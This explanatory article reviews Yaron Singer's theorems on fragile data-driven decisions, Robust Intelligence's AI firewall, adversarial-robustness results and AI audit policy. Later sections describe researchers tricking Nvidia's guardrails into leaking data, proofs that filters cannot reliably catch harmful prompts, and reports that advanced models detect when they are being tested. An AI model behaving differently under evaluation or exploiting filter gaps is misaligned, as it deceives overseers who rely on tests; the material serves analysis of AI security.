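# Yaron Singer on AI security, risk and validation

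## Singer's background and the argument that AI decisions are fragile

Yaron Singer is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems fail and builds software to prevent it. Singer first proved theorems, as a professor at Harvard, about the limits of decisions based on data, and has for years presented this mathematics as an "inconvenient truth" about algorithms. In 2019 Singer co-founded Robust Intelligence, a company that tests AI models, and became a vice president at Cisco when it bought the company in 2024. Singer argues that AI models fail by their nature, that people other than a model's builders, and separate software, should therefore test and guard it, and that companies should manage AI risk much as they manage computer security.

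### Career to 2019

Singer studied at Tel Aviv University and moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2007, according to *The man who's restoring common logic to artificial intelligence*, an interview in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. Singer received a doctorate in 2011 under the theorist Christos Papadimitriou, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Yaron Singer* page. While still a student, Singer founded a startup called Bidwave. Calcalist describes its product as a technology for finding influential people on social media, while Warner, in *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, describes a system for working out what to pay users who posted advertisements. The system combined machine learning with conventional algorithms and gave wrong answers. In *How To Make AI Safer & More Reliable* (2023), an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem, Singer recalled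 trying and failing to prove that the method was right, then starting to suspect that the failure had a deeper cause than a gap in the analysis.

Singer joined a four-person machine-learning research team at Google in 2011 and the Harvard faculty in 2013. In the summer of 2019, Singer started Robust Intelligence with Kojin Oshiba, an undergraduate who had special permission to take Singer's graduate seminar and went on to write papers with Singer. Warner says the company came after Singer got tenure at Harvard. Calcalist's tenure date of 2018 fits that account, but Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities* gives 2020, which would mean the company came first.

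Most of this story comes from people with a stake in it, and much of it from interviews with a founder. Warner wrote the profile for Sequoia Capital, the company's first investor, and the Harvard Magazine article discloses that its author worked at Robust Intelligence in 2021 and 2022. The theorems are more reliable because anyone can check their proofs.

### Models, decisions and two kinds of trouble

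A machine-learning model is a program that learns patterns from data and uses them to predict, classify or generate. In algorithmic decision-making, software uses a model's predictions to choose an action. For example, a lender's model might estimate the chance that an applicant will default, and a decision algorithm would then set the interest rate or refuse the loan. On another podcast, in the Practical AI episode *Eliminate AI failures*, Singer listed lending, insurance and the placing of police patrols as areas where such systems already operate.

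Distributional drift is a change in the world that makes the data a model receives differ from the data it was trained on. Singer's usual example is Zillow, the US property company, which bought homes at prices that a model helped to set. Singer says the model was trained on data from before the Covid-19 pandemic and did not account for the change when homes began to stay on the market longer. Zillow closed its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Singer's account is an outsider's, as Zillow was not a customer of Singer's company.

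Adversarial input is input that someone designs to make a model fail, such as a spam message with a few words altered to get past a filter. Singer also cites a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations. Users fed it racist material until it repeated the abuse, and Microsoft shut it down after about 36 hours, by Singer's recollection.

### The inconvenient truth

Singer presented the argument in dozens of university talks, according to Calcalist, and remembers a cool reception. People in industry and academia told Singer that the results could not be right, and some of the papers took three or four years to get published. Singer says the most receptive colleague was Leslie Valiant, who laid the foundations of the theory of machine learning and worked in the same department.

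Singer argues that an AI system's decisions can be far worse than the predictions behind them. A model's predictions are, in the words Warner quotes, "never exact", but the decision algorithm treats them as true. It searches for the option that is best according to the predictions, which may be far from the best option in reality.

Nobody disputes that predictions are inexact. The claim about decision algorithms describes ordinary optimization software well enough, though engineers can also build procedures that include a margin of error with each prediction. The conclusion is harder to establish, including how much worse "far worse" is.

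Singer likes to illustrate the argument with a navigation app such as Google Maps. A model predicts how long the drive from each intersection to the next will take, and an algorithm picks the route with the shortest total time. The host of What's Your Problem asked whether listeners should now trust the app's directions less. Singer answered yes, "from a fundamental mathematical perspective".

In a hypothetical example, a driver can take the ring road or go through town, and each route has ten segments. A segment takes 3 minutes on the ring road and 3.6 in town, so the true totals are 30 and 36 minutes. The model's predictions are 10 percent too high on the ring road and 10 percent too low in town, which gives predicted totals of 33 and 32.4 minutes. The algorithm therefore sends the driver through town, so prediction errors of 10 percent make the trip 20 percent longer than necessary.

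That is clearly worse, but it is close to the worst that can happen under these conditions. If the estimate for every segment is right to within 10 percent, so is the estimate for every route, and the chosen route can be at most 1.1/0.9 times the best one, or about 22 percent worse.

Real damage requires a different pattern of error. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the road network has 1,000 segments and the model is exactly right on all but one, a mountain road that takes 40 minutes but is predicted to take 2. The average error across all segments is only about two seconds, but every route over the mountain looks 38 minutes faster than it is, so a search for the fastest route tends to choose that road. Despite the model's excellent average accuracy, a mountain route with a predicted time of 28 minutes is chosen over the 30-minute ring road and actually takes 66 minutes.

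### Optimization from samples

Singer's best-known theorem on the fragility of AI decisions comes from *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, in which Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) asked whether one can optimize a function from the same data used to learn it.

They work mainly with coverage functions. Take sets $T_1, \ldots, T_n$ that cover parts of some universe, and give each member $a$ of the universe a weight $w(a)$. The value of a selection $S$ is the total weight of everything that the selected sets cover between them:

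$$f(S) = \sum_{a \,\in\, \bigcup_{i \in S} T_i} w(a)$$

If two sets cover the same item, it counts once. An advertiser faces this kind of problem when it can pay $k$ people to pass on a message and wants the message to reach as many different people as possible.

In optimization from samples, the decision-maker has only a record of past selections and their values, and cannot try out new ones. The record consists of pairs $(S_i, f(S_i))$, where each $S_i$ is drawn independently from some probability distribution. The number of pairs is polynomial in $n$, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. From this record, an algorithm must return a selection of at most $k$ items. A class of functions is $\alpha$-optimizable from samples if some algorithm can, with a fixed probability of success, return a selection whose expected value is at least $\alpha$ times the best possible. With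 $\alpha = 0.5$, that expected value would be at least half the optimum, however large the problem.

Coverage functions look like a promising case. They are learnable, in that a program can use polynomially many samples to construct a stand-in function that is accurate, to within any constant factor short of perfection, on most selections from the same distribution. They are also easy to optimize if the program can look up the value of any selection, because a known algorithm then gets at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the optimum.

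The theorem is that no algorithm given polynomially many samples, from any distribution, can guarantee an approximation better than $2^{-\Omega(\sqrt{\log n})}$ for maximizing a coverage function under a limit on the number of items. This quantity shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, so no algorithm can guarantee a fixed share of the optimum, even 1 percent, on large enough problems. More computing power does not help, because the samples lack the necessary information.

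In the proof, Balkanski and colleagues divide a small part of the items into groups of $k$ and secretly make one group good and the rest bad. The remaining items, by far the majority, are "masking" items. The value keeps rising as more members of the good group are added, but it levels off for a bad group because its members increasingly cover the same things. As long as a selection contains only a handful of members from any group, however, good and bad groups yield exactly the same value. The hard part of the proof is finding coverage functions that agree on small sets but differ on large ones. They reduce this to solving a system of linear equations for the right mixture of simpler functions.

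In one version of the construction, ignoring small corrections, 100,000 items would include ten groups of 100, and all the other items would be masking items. The proof is about what happens as $n$ grows, so these figures only convey the scale. A sample of up to about 1,000 items contains roughly one member of each group, too few to tell a good group from a bad one. A larger sample contains so many masking items that they cover everything by themselves, so the total is the same whichever group is good. Selecting masking items doesn't help the decision-maker, because 100 of them cover only about a tenth of what there is to cover. Even if an algorithm works out the entire division into groups from the data, it still has no basis for picking one of the ten.

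So the stand-in function can be accurate on nearly every selection that resembles the past but useless for the one that matters, which is 100 members of the same group. The past data never contained that selection.

### Exponential data and tiny errors

In an interview on Practical AI, Singer also said that the data needed for good decisions is "exponential in the dimension of the input", and that "infinitely small errors" in a model can lead to "arbitrarily bad" results. Each of these mathematical claims is based on a paper.

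The claim about data matches the main result of *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2017). A convex function is bowl-shaped, with no false valleys where a search for the lowest point could get stuck, so convex problems are usually considered tractable. Balkanski and Singer proved that, in general, the number of samples needed for any non-trivial approximation to the optimum is exponential in the dimension, which is the number of quantities one can adjust. This holds even when the function is learnable in Valiant's standard sense. If the number of samples doubled with each added quantity, fifty quantities would require about $10^{15}$ samples.

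For the claim about errors the source is Singer and Vondrák, in *Information-theoretic lower bounds for convex optimization with erroneous oracles*. Here the algorithm may ask for the function's value at any point it likes, but each answer can be slightly off, and the errors may follow whatever pattern does the most harm. One of their proofs is simple enough to sketch. Picture $n$ dials, each of which one can set anywhere between 0 and 1. Half of them, secretly, raise a cost when turned up, and the other half lower it:

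$$f(x) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{i \in A} x_i - \sum_{j \in B} x_j\Big)$$

Turning up only the dials in $B$ lowers the cost to 0. But an algorithm without information about which dials are in $B$ will, with almost any setting it tries, turn up the two halves by nearly equal amounts, and the true cost will be very close to 1/2. If an oracle (the source of the answers) rounds all such values to exactly 1/2, each answer is only slightly wrong, but those answers contain no information about which dials are in $A$ and which are in $B$. With a million dials and errors of at most 0.025, the proof's bound implies that even $10^{22}$ queries would almost certainly leave the algorithm with a cost of at least 0.475.

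"Arbitrarily bad" describes another of their results even better. For some convex functions over a polytope (a region with flat sides), if the answers to its queries have any fixed percentage error, an algorithm cannot guarantee any finite approximation ratio unless it makes exponentially many queries. The ratio is infinite because the true minimum in the construction is exactly zero. The algorithm also does badly in absolute terms, since it removes almost none of the value it was supposed to reduce to zero.

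*Submodular Optimization under Noise* (Hassidim and Singer, 2016) examined the question for submodular functions, which have diminishing returns and include coverage functions. Balkanski and colleagues note that here too, perturbations within a small constant factor can limit an algorithm to roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the optimum.

### From theorem to slogan

The theorems refute the common assumption that a model which predicts well is good enough to optimize over. Singer goes further when speaking. On Practical AI, Singer recounted the Harvard research, asked whether imperfect models allow good algorithmic decisions, and said that "the answer is mathematically no". An accurate summary of the mathematics would be "not in general". On What's Your Problem, Singer called the quality of such decisions "very poor". The abstract of Singer's talk to fellow researchers, *Some Limitations and Possibilities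 Toward Data-Driven Optimization*, is more careful, saying that "in some cases" the existing theory of learning cannot guarantee good outcomes, and that in others estimation errors can lead to poor ones.

All of these are worst-case results. For any algorithm, the proofs construct a function on which it does badly, but they do not show how often similar functions occur in a bank or an airline. Applying the theorem to a working system would require showing that the system's objective has the hidden structure, or at least that its data leave out the region where the decision falls. The second condition is plausible for many systems, but it has to be checked case by case.

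Singer's own papers also identify cases where optimization tolerates imperfect data, and the navigation example mostly fits them. A route's travel time is the sum of the times for its segments. Singer and Vondrák list linear functions with percentage errors among the "benign cases", where an error of $\varepsilon$ in the answers worsens the result by only about $\varepsilon$. Balkanski and colleagues show that additive functions can be optimized almost perfectly from samples, provided that each item enters the samples independently and neither too rarely nor too often. (Their theorem is about picking $k$ items, not a connected path, so it does not apply exactly as stated.) These cases are narrow, however, since many of Singer and Vondrák's impossibility results already hold for a linear function plus a constant. A road whose travel time is badly wrong in the data also violates the assumption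 of small percentage errors.

The guarantees decline gradually between additive functions and the worst case. A submodular function's curvature $c$ measures how much of an item's stand-alone value other items can make redundant, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. For samples from a uniform distribution, the best achievable share of the optimum is $(1-c)/(1+c-c^2)$, which is 40 percent if no item can lose more than half its value. Small errors also do serious harm only above a certain size. Singer and Vondrák point out that random errors tend to average out over repeated queries near the same point. For errors that do not average out, *Information-Theoretic Upper Bounds for Deterministic Noise in Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2023) cites a threshold from work by Li and Risteski. When the goal is to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on well-shaped regions, errors below roughly $\varepsilon^2/\sqrt{n}$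 or $\varepsilon/n$, whichever is larger, do no serious harm. With 10,000 dimensions and a target of 0.1, that means errors of about one in 10,000. Few learned models are that accurate everywhere, so this qualification weakens Singer's point less than the others do.

Richer data can overcome this barrier. In *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2020) let each sample show which members of the universe a selection covered, not just how many. An advertiser, for example, would know who saw the message. An efficient algorithm can then achieve about 32 percent of the optimum, or nearly 63 percent when the samples are uniformly random selections of exactly $k$ items (within certain limits on the problem's size). The result requires three assumptions: every sample must itself be a permitted selection, every item must appear often enough, and the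 presence of one item must not make others more likely. Chen and colleagues prove that dropping any one of these removes the constant-factor guarantee. Many companies hold such data, but it is much less certain that past business decisions satisfy the third assumption, since people tend to choose things in bundles.

The theorem about samples also assumes a single decision from a fixed record. But a navigation company sees every day how long its recommended routes took, and an online shop can try two prices and compare the results. Balkanski and colleagues distinguish their setting from online learning and reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm acts, observes the result and acts again. With such feedback, the navigation company would discover the problem with the mountain road after the first few drivers had taken it.

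The theorems also do not explain the failures that Singer usually describes alongside them. Optimization from samples assumes that all the data come from one unchanging distribution, so the theorem does not cover Zillow's trouble with the pandemic or the Microsoft chatbot, which learned from data that people had corrupted. Both kinds of failure are real hazards, but the evidence for them is empirical.

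None of these papers discusses language models. The proofs concern selecting items, or points in a region, to maximize or minimize a numerical objective, and applying them to a program that writes text would take a good deal of further argument. In 2023 Singer extended the reasoning to generative AI, arguing that small mistakes have major consequences once a model writes code or places orders. That is plausible, but it doesn't depend on the theorems. Singer also credits the impossibility results with leading to the idea of decoupling, which makes protecting a model a separate task from building it. The results don't logically imply decoupling, since every sample in the 2015 theorem is correct and a filter for bad data would find nothing to remove.

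## Testing and protecting models separately from building them

Singer gave two arguments for testing and protecting models separately from building them on Practical AI, in an episode released around the start of 2022. The mathematical argument is that training a model to withstand adversarial input ruins its accuracy on everything else. The engineering argument is that programmers don't write antivirus software and a firewall for every application, and Singer thinks AI developers shouldn't have to either. Robust Intelligence therefore left its customers' models unchanged and tried to catch bad data before it reached them, which Singer called a "much, much simpler task".

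### The fall from 98 to 37 percent

Singer said that retraining an image classifier to make it reasonably robust lowers its accuracy from 98 percent to 37 percent. Singer attributed the figure to the best known result, which was then two or three years old, but did not name the paper. Later in the interview Singer called the drop "just a mathematical fact", but it is an experimental result for a particular training method and set of images, and a better method can improve on it.

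"Accuracy" is also ambiguous here. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines two error rates for a classifier $f$:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\big], \qquad R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(\hat{x}) \neq y\}\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\hat{x}$ is the image after an attacker has altered it by at most $\varepsilon$. The normal error $R(f)$ is the share of ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. The robust error $R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f)$ also counts an image as wrong if any permitted alteration would fool the classifier. Accuracy under attack therefore can't be higher than accuracy on ordinary images, and it is usually much lower.

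The standard way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, in which a program alters images to fool the model during training and adds them to the training examples. Aleksander Madry and colleagues established the method in 2018 with experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. They let the attacker change each color value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from about 4 percent to 46. It lowered accuracy on normal images by 8 points, from about 95 percent to 87, whereas Singer's figures imply a drop of 61 points. Singer may have compared a normal accuracy of 98 percent with an accuracy under attack of 37 percent. His number could also come from one of the methods that prove a classifier's robustness instead of measuring it, since those lower normal accuracy much more.

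The results have improved since. Tramèr gives the 2021 record on CIFAR-10, without extra training data, as about 79 percent accuracy under attacks of up to 4 steps. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74 percent under attacks of up to 8 steps, and about 94 percent on normal images. About a quarter of the images were still open to attack, even though the task is easy and the attacker may make only tiny changes.

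Singer's argument is weaker with the corrected figure, but it still holds. Singer supposed that 0.001 percent of input is bad, or ten items in a million. If accuracy on the rest fell from 98 percent to 37, the company would accept 610,000 extra mistakes to protect those ten. With Madry's figures it would accept 80,000, which is still far too many. But the same arithmetic applies to a separate filter, which would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every ten real attacks if it wrongly stopped 1 percent of good input. The tradeoff is different for a fraud-detection team, which, as Singer pointed out, faces adversarial input constantly.

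### How the stress test and the firewall work

Bad input rarely makes a model crash. The model still returns a prediction, and nobody notices that it is wrong. In *Catching edge cases in AI*, Harris puts these silent errors first among the lessons of a podcast interview with Singer, who wanted AI developers to adopt two habits from software engineering. One is to write the tests before the program that has to pass them. The other is fuzzing, a computer security technique in which a tool feeds a program large amounts of usually random input to try to break it.

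Singer's stress test runs a series of automated tests on a model, such as shifting the distribution of the data or inserting a category absent from the training data, and measures how the predictions change. The results are then used to train the AI firewall, which sits between the incoming data and the model.

Singer's favorite example is a form on which someone enters a year of birth instead of an age. Suppose the model predicts whether a person will earn more than $100,000 next year. The firewall has learned from past data that ages normally run from about 10 to 90, and the stress test has measured how much changing the age changes the prediction. An age of 1985 is far outside the normal range, in a field that matters to the prediction. The firewall can then alert someone, or replace 1985 with a typical value, such as the most common age in the data, for the model to use.

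Measuring the effect matters because the same error can badly distort one model's output and leave another's unchanged. An invented insurance formula that adds $10 to the premium for each year of age would charge a 36-year-old $19,850 for age instead of $360 if the age were entered as 1985. A model that checks only whether the customer is over 65 would wrongly classify the same person as over 65, and a model that ignores age would not be affected. On What's Your Problem, Singer said that customers find such errors "all the time", citing prices at the travel company Expedia that were entered in yen instead of dollars.

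For decades, programmers have written one-line rules that could catch an age of 1985. The firewall adds scale by learning the normal ranges itself for every field of every model, and Singer expected companies with hundreds of models to have thousands a year later. The substitution is the weakest step. If a 70-year-old's birth year, 1951, is entered as the age and the most common age is 35, the firewall replaces it with 35, which is believable but wrong, and the insurer prices the policy for someone half the customer's age. The error is again silent unless the firewall also raises an alert. The firewall also misses a 36 typed as 63, because 63 is within the normal range.

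Customers could install the software in two ways. As a firewall, it could stop a bad record before the model used it, and it needed one line of code on the server that ran the model. The lighter version only read the log of past inputs and predictions and kept testing them in the background, so it could not block bad records or slow down or break the customer's system.

Singer acknowledged a limit to both: "you discover whatever it is that you test for." Testers who never compare a model's error rates between groups of people won't find out that the model is biased. In 2023, Singer told What's Your Problem that the company's mission was to eliminate AI risk, then added that the firewall could protect only against things the company knew how to test for. Protection against drift and protection against attackers also require different algorithms, as Singer acknowledged, so success at one is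 not evidence of success at the other, even if customers can buy both in one product.

### Would it have saved Zillow?

Singer told Calcalist that at Zillow the firewall "could have detected the failure in advance" by picking up a change in the usual distribution of the time homes spent on the market. He said that before the pandemic, a home that didn't sell in about a week would probably fall in price.

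Zillow gave a different explanation. In November 2021 its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected, that its forecasts had been both too high and too low, and that expanding the business would expose Zillow to too much financial risk. The company wrote down the value of its homes by about $300 million because it had bought many of them that summer for more than it now expected to sell them for. By then the pandemic was well over a year old, so newer data were available. Homes in the United States were also selling unusually fast in 2021.

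Both accounts involve a changing market, and Zillow's does not rule out drift. But a check on incoming data finds only some kinds of drift. The size, age and location of the houses on offer may look normal while the price that buyers will pay in six months changes. The firewall would have nothing to flag until the sale prices came in. An alert also would not have settled the business question of how much money to stake on the forecasts. Singer was more cautious by 2023, first answering that "we should ask" Zillow whether AI was to blame, then saying that Robust Intelligence believed it was. Singer also mentioned another real estate company, a customer, whose tests had found drift and unclean data that distorted its model's results, but did not name the company or give any figures.

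### Is catching bad input much simpler?

An age of 1985 is easy to catch because it is absurd, but attackers try to make their input look normal. For such input, a theorem by Tramèr challenges Singer's premise. The theorem concerns a detector, meaning a classifier that may also reject an image. The detector must label ordinary images correctly, and must either reject or correctly label every image that an attacker has altered by up to $\varepsilon$. Tramèr proves that anyone who has such a detector can use it to build a classifier that withstands attacks of up to $\varepsilon/2$ without rejecting any images.

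Suppose the detector copes with changes of up to 8 steps, and the new classifier receives an image that someone has altered by up to 4. The classifier first runs the detector and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within 4 steps for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. At least one such image exists, namely the original. Every image in the search is within 4 + 4 = 8 steps of the original, so any label the detector gives it is correct.

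The search would take far too long in practice. But Tramèr argues that the construction needs no additional data, and that researchers know of no way to gain robustness through computing time alone. A claim to detect attacks of 8 steps should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify correctly under attacks of 4 steps. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Other researchers had already broken many of these detectors completely.

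A converse theorem turns a classifier that withstands changes of size $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector that withstands changes of size $\varepsilon$, again by a slow search. But the detector's accuracy on normal images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack. If that were 79 percent, the 2021 record, the detector would reject or mislabel about a fifth of normal images. So the trade-off that Singer hoped to avoid by decoupling can return in the detector. Detection covers changes twice as large, but that advantage hardly makes it "much, much simpler".

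Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result for language models in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They study a filter that inspects prompts before an untrusted model receives them. They assume that the filter has less computing time than the model, since a company with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model. They show that for some models, every such filter will fail to tell some harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that some puzzles are quick to set but can't be solved without a certain amount of computation, which the model has time to do and the filter does not.

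Checking the model's answers does not solve the problem either. Ball and colleagues show that for some models and standards of harm, no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if it runs longer than the model. They find a similar barrier for filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it, as the firewall did when it rewrote an age, although that result assumes that a sufficiently resilient watermark exists. They conclude that filters cannot make a model safe if they have only "black-box" access, which lets them query the model but not look inside it. Singer's firewall learned about models this way, from their inputs and outputs.

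These are existence proofs, like Singer's theorems on the fragility of decisions. Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, and they do not estimate how many attacks a filter would miss in ordinary use. A filter doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In the 1980s Fred Cohen proved that no program can recognize every computer virus, but antivirus software still became a large industry. Singer's comparison with antivirus is therefore apt, but antivirus vendors cannot promise to eliminate the risk.

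### Independent of whom?

Singer's principle can mean that the protection is separate software, that a separate team is responsible for it, or that an outside body with no stake in the result does the testing. A company can have one of these without the others. An engineer can install a firewall on a model of their own, and a bank's validation department still works for the bank. (US bank regulators issued guidance in 2011 that people who did not build a model should validate it, so a separate team was not a new idea.)

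The 98-to-37 argument supports only putting protection in separate software. It concerns a drawback of a training method, which is the same whether the model's builders or outsiders write the filter. The antivirus argument also supports having separate people do the work, because protection is a specialized job. Neither argument shows that the tester must have no stake in the result. That would require a premise about incentives, such as that people who want to release a model will not look very hard for reasons to delay it.

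Robust Intelligence was an outside company, but it had a financial stake in its test results because it sold both the test and the remedy. NVIDIA's *Robust Intelligence CEO Yaron Singer on the AI Podcast* presents the two as a single product, a firewall that protects models by constantly stress-testing them. Singer told Calcalist that the company emailed businesses it had never met, showed them their systems' failures, and usually had them as customers within three or four weeks. A company that sells this way has an incentive to find faults, which is useful to a buyer who wants to know about them but makes its tests a worse basis for judging whether a model is safe enough. Once the customer has bought the firewall, the company also has an incentive to show in the next test that it works.

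Independence is also not enough if an outside tester can see only the model's outputs. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that the most advanced models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior in use. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that external evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internals. Apollo would benefit from such access, but Ball and colleagues' theorems support the same conclusion. A tester that is organizationally separate from the developer may still need much of the developer's information.

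### Two forecasts for 2025

At the end of the Practical AI interview, Singer predicted that regulation would require any organization whose AI can affect people to undergo stress-testing by a third party. He also predicted that it would be hard to find a company that did not protect its models with an AI firewall. He agreed that the start of 2025 would be a good time to check both forecasts.

New York City came closest to mandatory testing. Its Local Law 144, which the city council passed shortly before the interview and the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to select people for jobs or promotions. Employers must obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. The city's rules exclude anyone who helped develop the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor, which meets the strictest of the three senses of independence. But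 the audit only compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. It does not cover drift, faulty data or attacks, and the law does not apply to other uses of AI or outside the city.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is far broader and requires risk management and testing for "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide on loans or jobs. Most makers of these systems may assess their own compliance. Outside assessment is mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed it. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 or later.

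U.S. legislators took up the idea well after Singer's date, and for a much smaller group of companies. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which would have required independent audits of large developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

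In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals, none of them law. The MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations, which is close to what Singer predicted. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including internal deployment. MONITOR would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

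Meanwhile, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that they will hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that where governments do regulate frontier AI, the emerging consensus is instead that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Singer was right that outside testing would become a serious policy idea, but his forecast failed. In 2025 most organizations whose AI affected people were not required to have it tested by outsiders, and in December 2026 they still aren't.

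The firewall forecast is harder to judge. Companies seldom disclose how they protect their models, reliable adoption figures are lacking, and the term "AI firewall" has no fixed meaning. If it includes the content filters that come with many commercial language models, many companies have one, often without having chosen it. If it means separate software that learns what normal input looks like and protects a company's own predictive models, as it did in the interview, there is no good evidence that use is close to universal. Robust Intelligence had dozens of customers at the time, according to Calcalist. Singer gave that newspaper a safer forecast, that within five years, by early 2027, practically every company would use AI and so would *need* a firewall. This version is safer because companies can need firewalls without buying them.

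## AI risk as a security problem, and the adoption of generative AI

When Singer made those forecasts, security was only part of what Robust Intelligence sold. The host of Practical AI asked whether it mattered if a model failed because of an attacker or because the world had changed, and Singer answered "yes and no". The algorithms differ, but the company treated both problems as risk because customers simply want their models not to fail. In that sense, Singer said, "the root cause does not really matter". Covering both problems also gave the company more people to sell to. Singer described a business whose fraud team worries about criminals while its forecasting team worries about rainy days.

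Robust Intelligence made its first sale in September 2020, to the travel company Expedia. Warner writes that Expedia's vice president of data science wanted the product for quality assurance, perhaps more than for security. Many of Expedia's researchers had doctorates but lacked coding expertise, and the software could help find faults in their models. Other buyers considered security early on. An engineer at JPMorgan Chase saw no need for the product in 2019, but the bank's head of AI and quantum security soon promised a budget for it. Still, most of the failures that Singer described to Calcalist around the start of 2022, such as a birth year entered as an age, involved no attacker.

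### A new product for generative AI

ChatGPT nearly ended this business. In January 2023 a consulting company was about to sign a seven-figure contract when one of its managers called Singer. By Warner's account, the company's chief executive had just returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where the talk was all about large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The chief executive now doubted that a product for protecting predictive models was still relevant. Other customers also paused their spending. Singer proposed that Oshiba lead two engineers in building a prototype firewall for generative AI within six weeks, and within six months the whole company was working on it.

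The old firewall learned the normal range of each field in a table. A prompt has no such fields, and an attack can look like an ordinary sentence, so the new firewall had to classify the request in a text. It also had to check the model's answers, which might contain a customer's address or abusive language.

Singer's vocabulary changed along with the product. The first half of an August 2023 conversation on What's Your Problem was about bad data and drift, but in the second half Singer compared attacks on language models to the known flaws that security teams look for in open-source code. By 2025, when Singer spoke to Harvard Magazine, attacks were the main subject: manipulated prompts, poisoned training data, and "jailbreaks" that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

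The new vocabulary implies a different standard. Quality assurance is about how often a model fails on its normal input, while security is about the worst input anyone can find. A model that fails once in a million prompts is excellent by the first standard but may be useless by the second, because an attacker who finds the one bad prompt can send it repeatedly. The reason for the change was commercial, however. Customers had stopped paying for the old product, and Warner mentions no new research result behind the decision.

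In June 2023, researchers at Robust Intelligence got Nvidia's guardrail software to release personal data it was meant to protect, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia’s AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023). They advised their clients to avoid the product. After the newspaper asked for comment, Nvidia told Robust Intelligence it had fixed one of the root causes. Jonathan Cohen, a vice president at Nvidia, called the software a "starting point" for developers and said the research had identified further steps needed before a company could use it in production. He added that Nvidia had received no other reports of misbehavior.

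That reply is a concession on the main point, because a customer who only installed the guardrails would not have been safe. But Robust Intelligence sold a competing safeguard, and the guardrails' failure is not evidence that its own product would have worked better.

### Likelihood, impact and attack surface

In the 2023 interview Singer divided risk into the likelihood that something bad happens and the impact if it does. For a model in regular use, one can write the expected loss as

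$$\text{expected loss} = N \times p \times L$$

where $N$ is the number of times people use the model, $p$ is the chance that a single use goes wrong, and $L$ is the average cost of a failure.

Suppose a model fails once in a million prompts. A company whose staff send it 10,000 prompts a year can expect about one failure per century. If the public sends the same model 100 million prompts, it will fail about 100 times. This is why Singer worried about the "hundreds of millions of people" using ChatGPT.

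Singer called the number of ways to access a model its "surface area", which is close to what security engineers call the attack surface. But the argument combined increased use with new means of access. When more people type into the same chat window, there are more chances for a failure. When a company connects the model to its email, any stranger can put text in front of the model by sending a message, which can be dangerous even if the number of prompts stays the same.

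The calculation also treats $p$ as fixed, which is reasonable for accidents but not for attacks. Attackers look for prompts that work and share them, so the 100 failures could become 100,000 within days. But once the model's owner learns of the trick, a single fix may stop all of them.

Impact grows when a model can act as well as answer. If each of the 100 failures is an embarrassing sentence that costs $50 of staff time, the total is $5,000. If the model can also place orders and each failure costs $2,000, the total is $200,000. Singer said the company was still working out how to validate "chaining", in which one AI system's output triggers the next. Errors add up along a chain. If each step works 99.9 percent of the time, errors are independent and no later step corrects them, a chain of 100 steps works only about 90 percent of the time.

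Singer said in 2023 that people were "getting close" to ordering from Amazon through generative AI. Three years later, consumer products that do this are ordinary, so the possible impact of a failure has grown, as he expected.

### Advice to companies

Singer has never advised companies to stay away from AI. When Calcalist asked about the fear that machines will take over, Singer compared AI to vehicles, which are useful, neither good nor bad, and sometimes kill people. Society responded by using seat belts and working to prevent accidents. The comparison suits a model that helps a person with a task, but it is less apt for an agent that chooses its own next step, because protections like seat belts don't help much when no person is in control.

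Singer's first piece of advice on *What's Your Problem* was to run "exhaustive validation and testing" before using a model. Testers can't be literally exhaustive with a chatbot and can only sample its possible inputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ sequences of twenty words.

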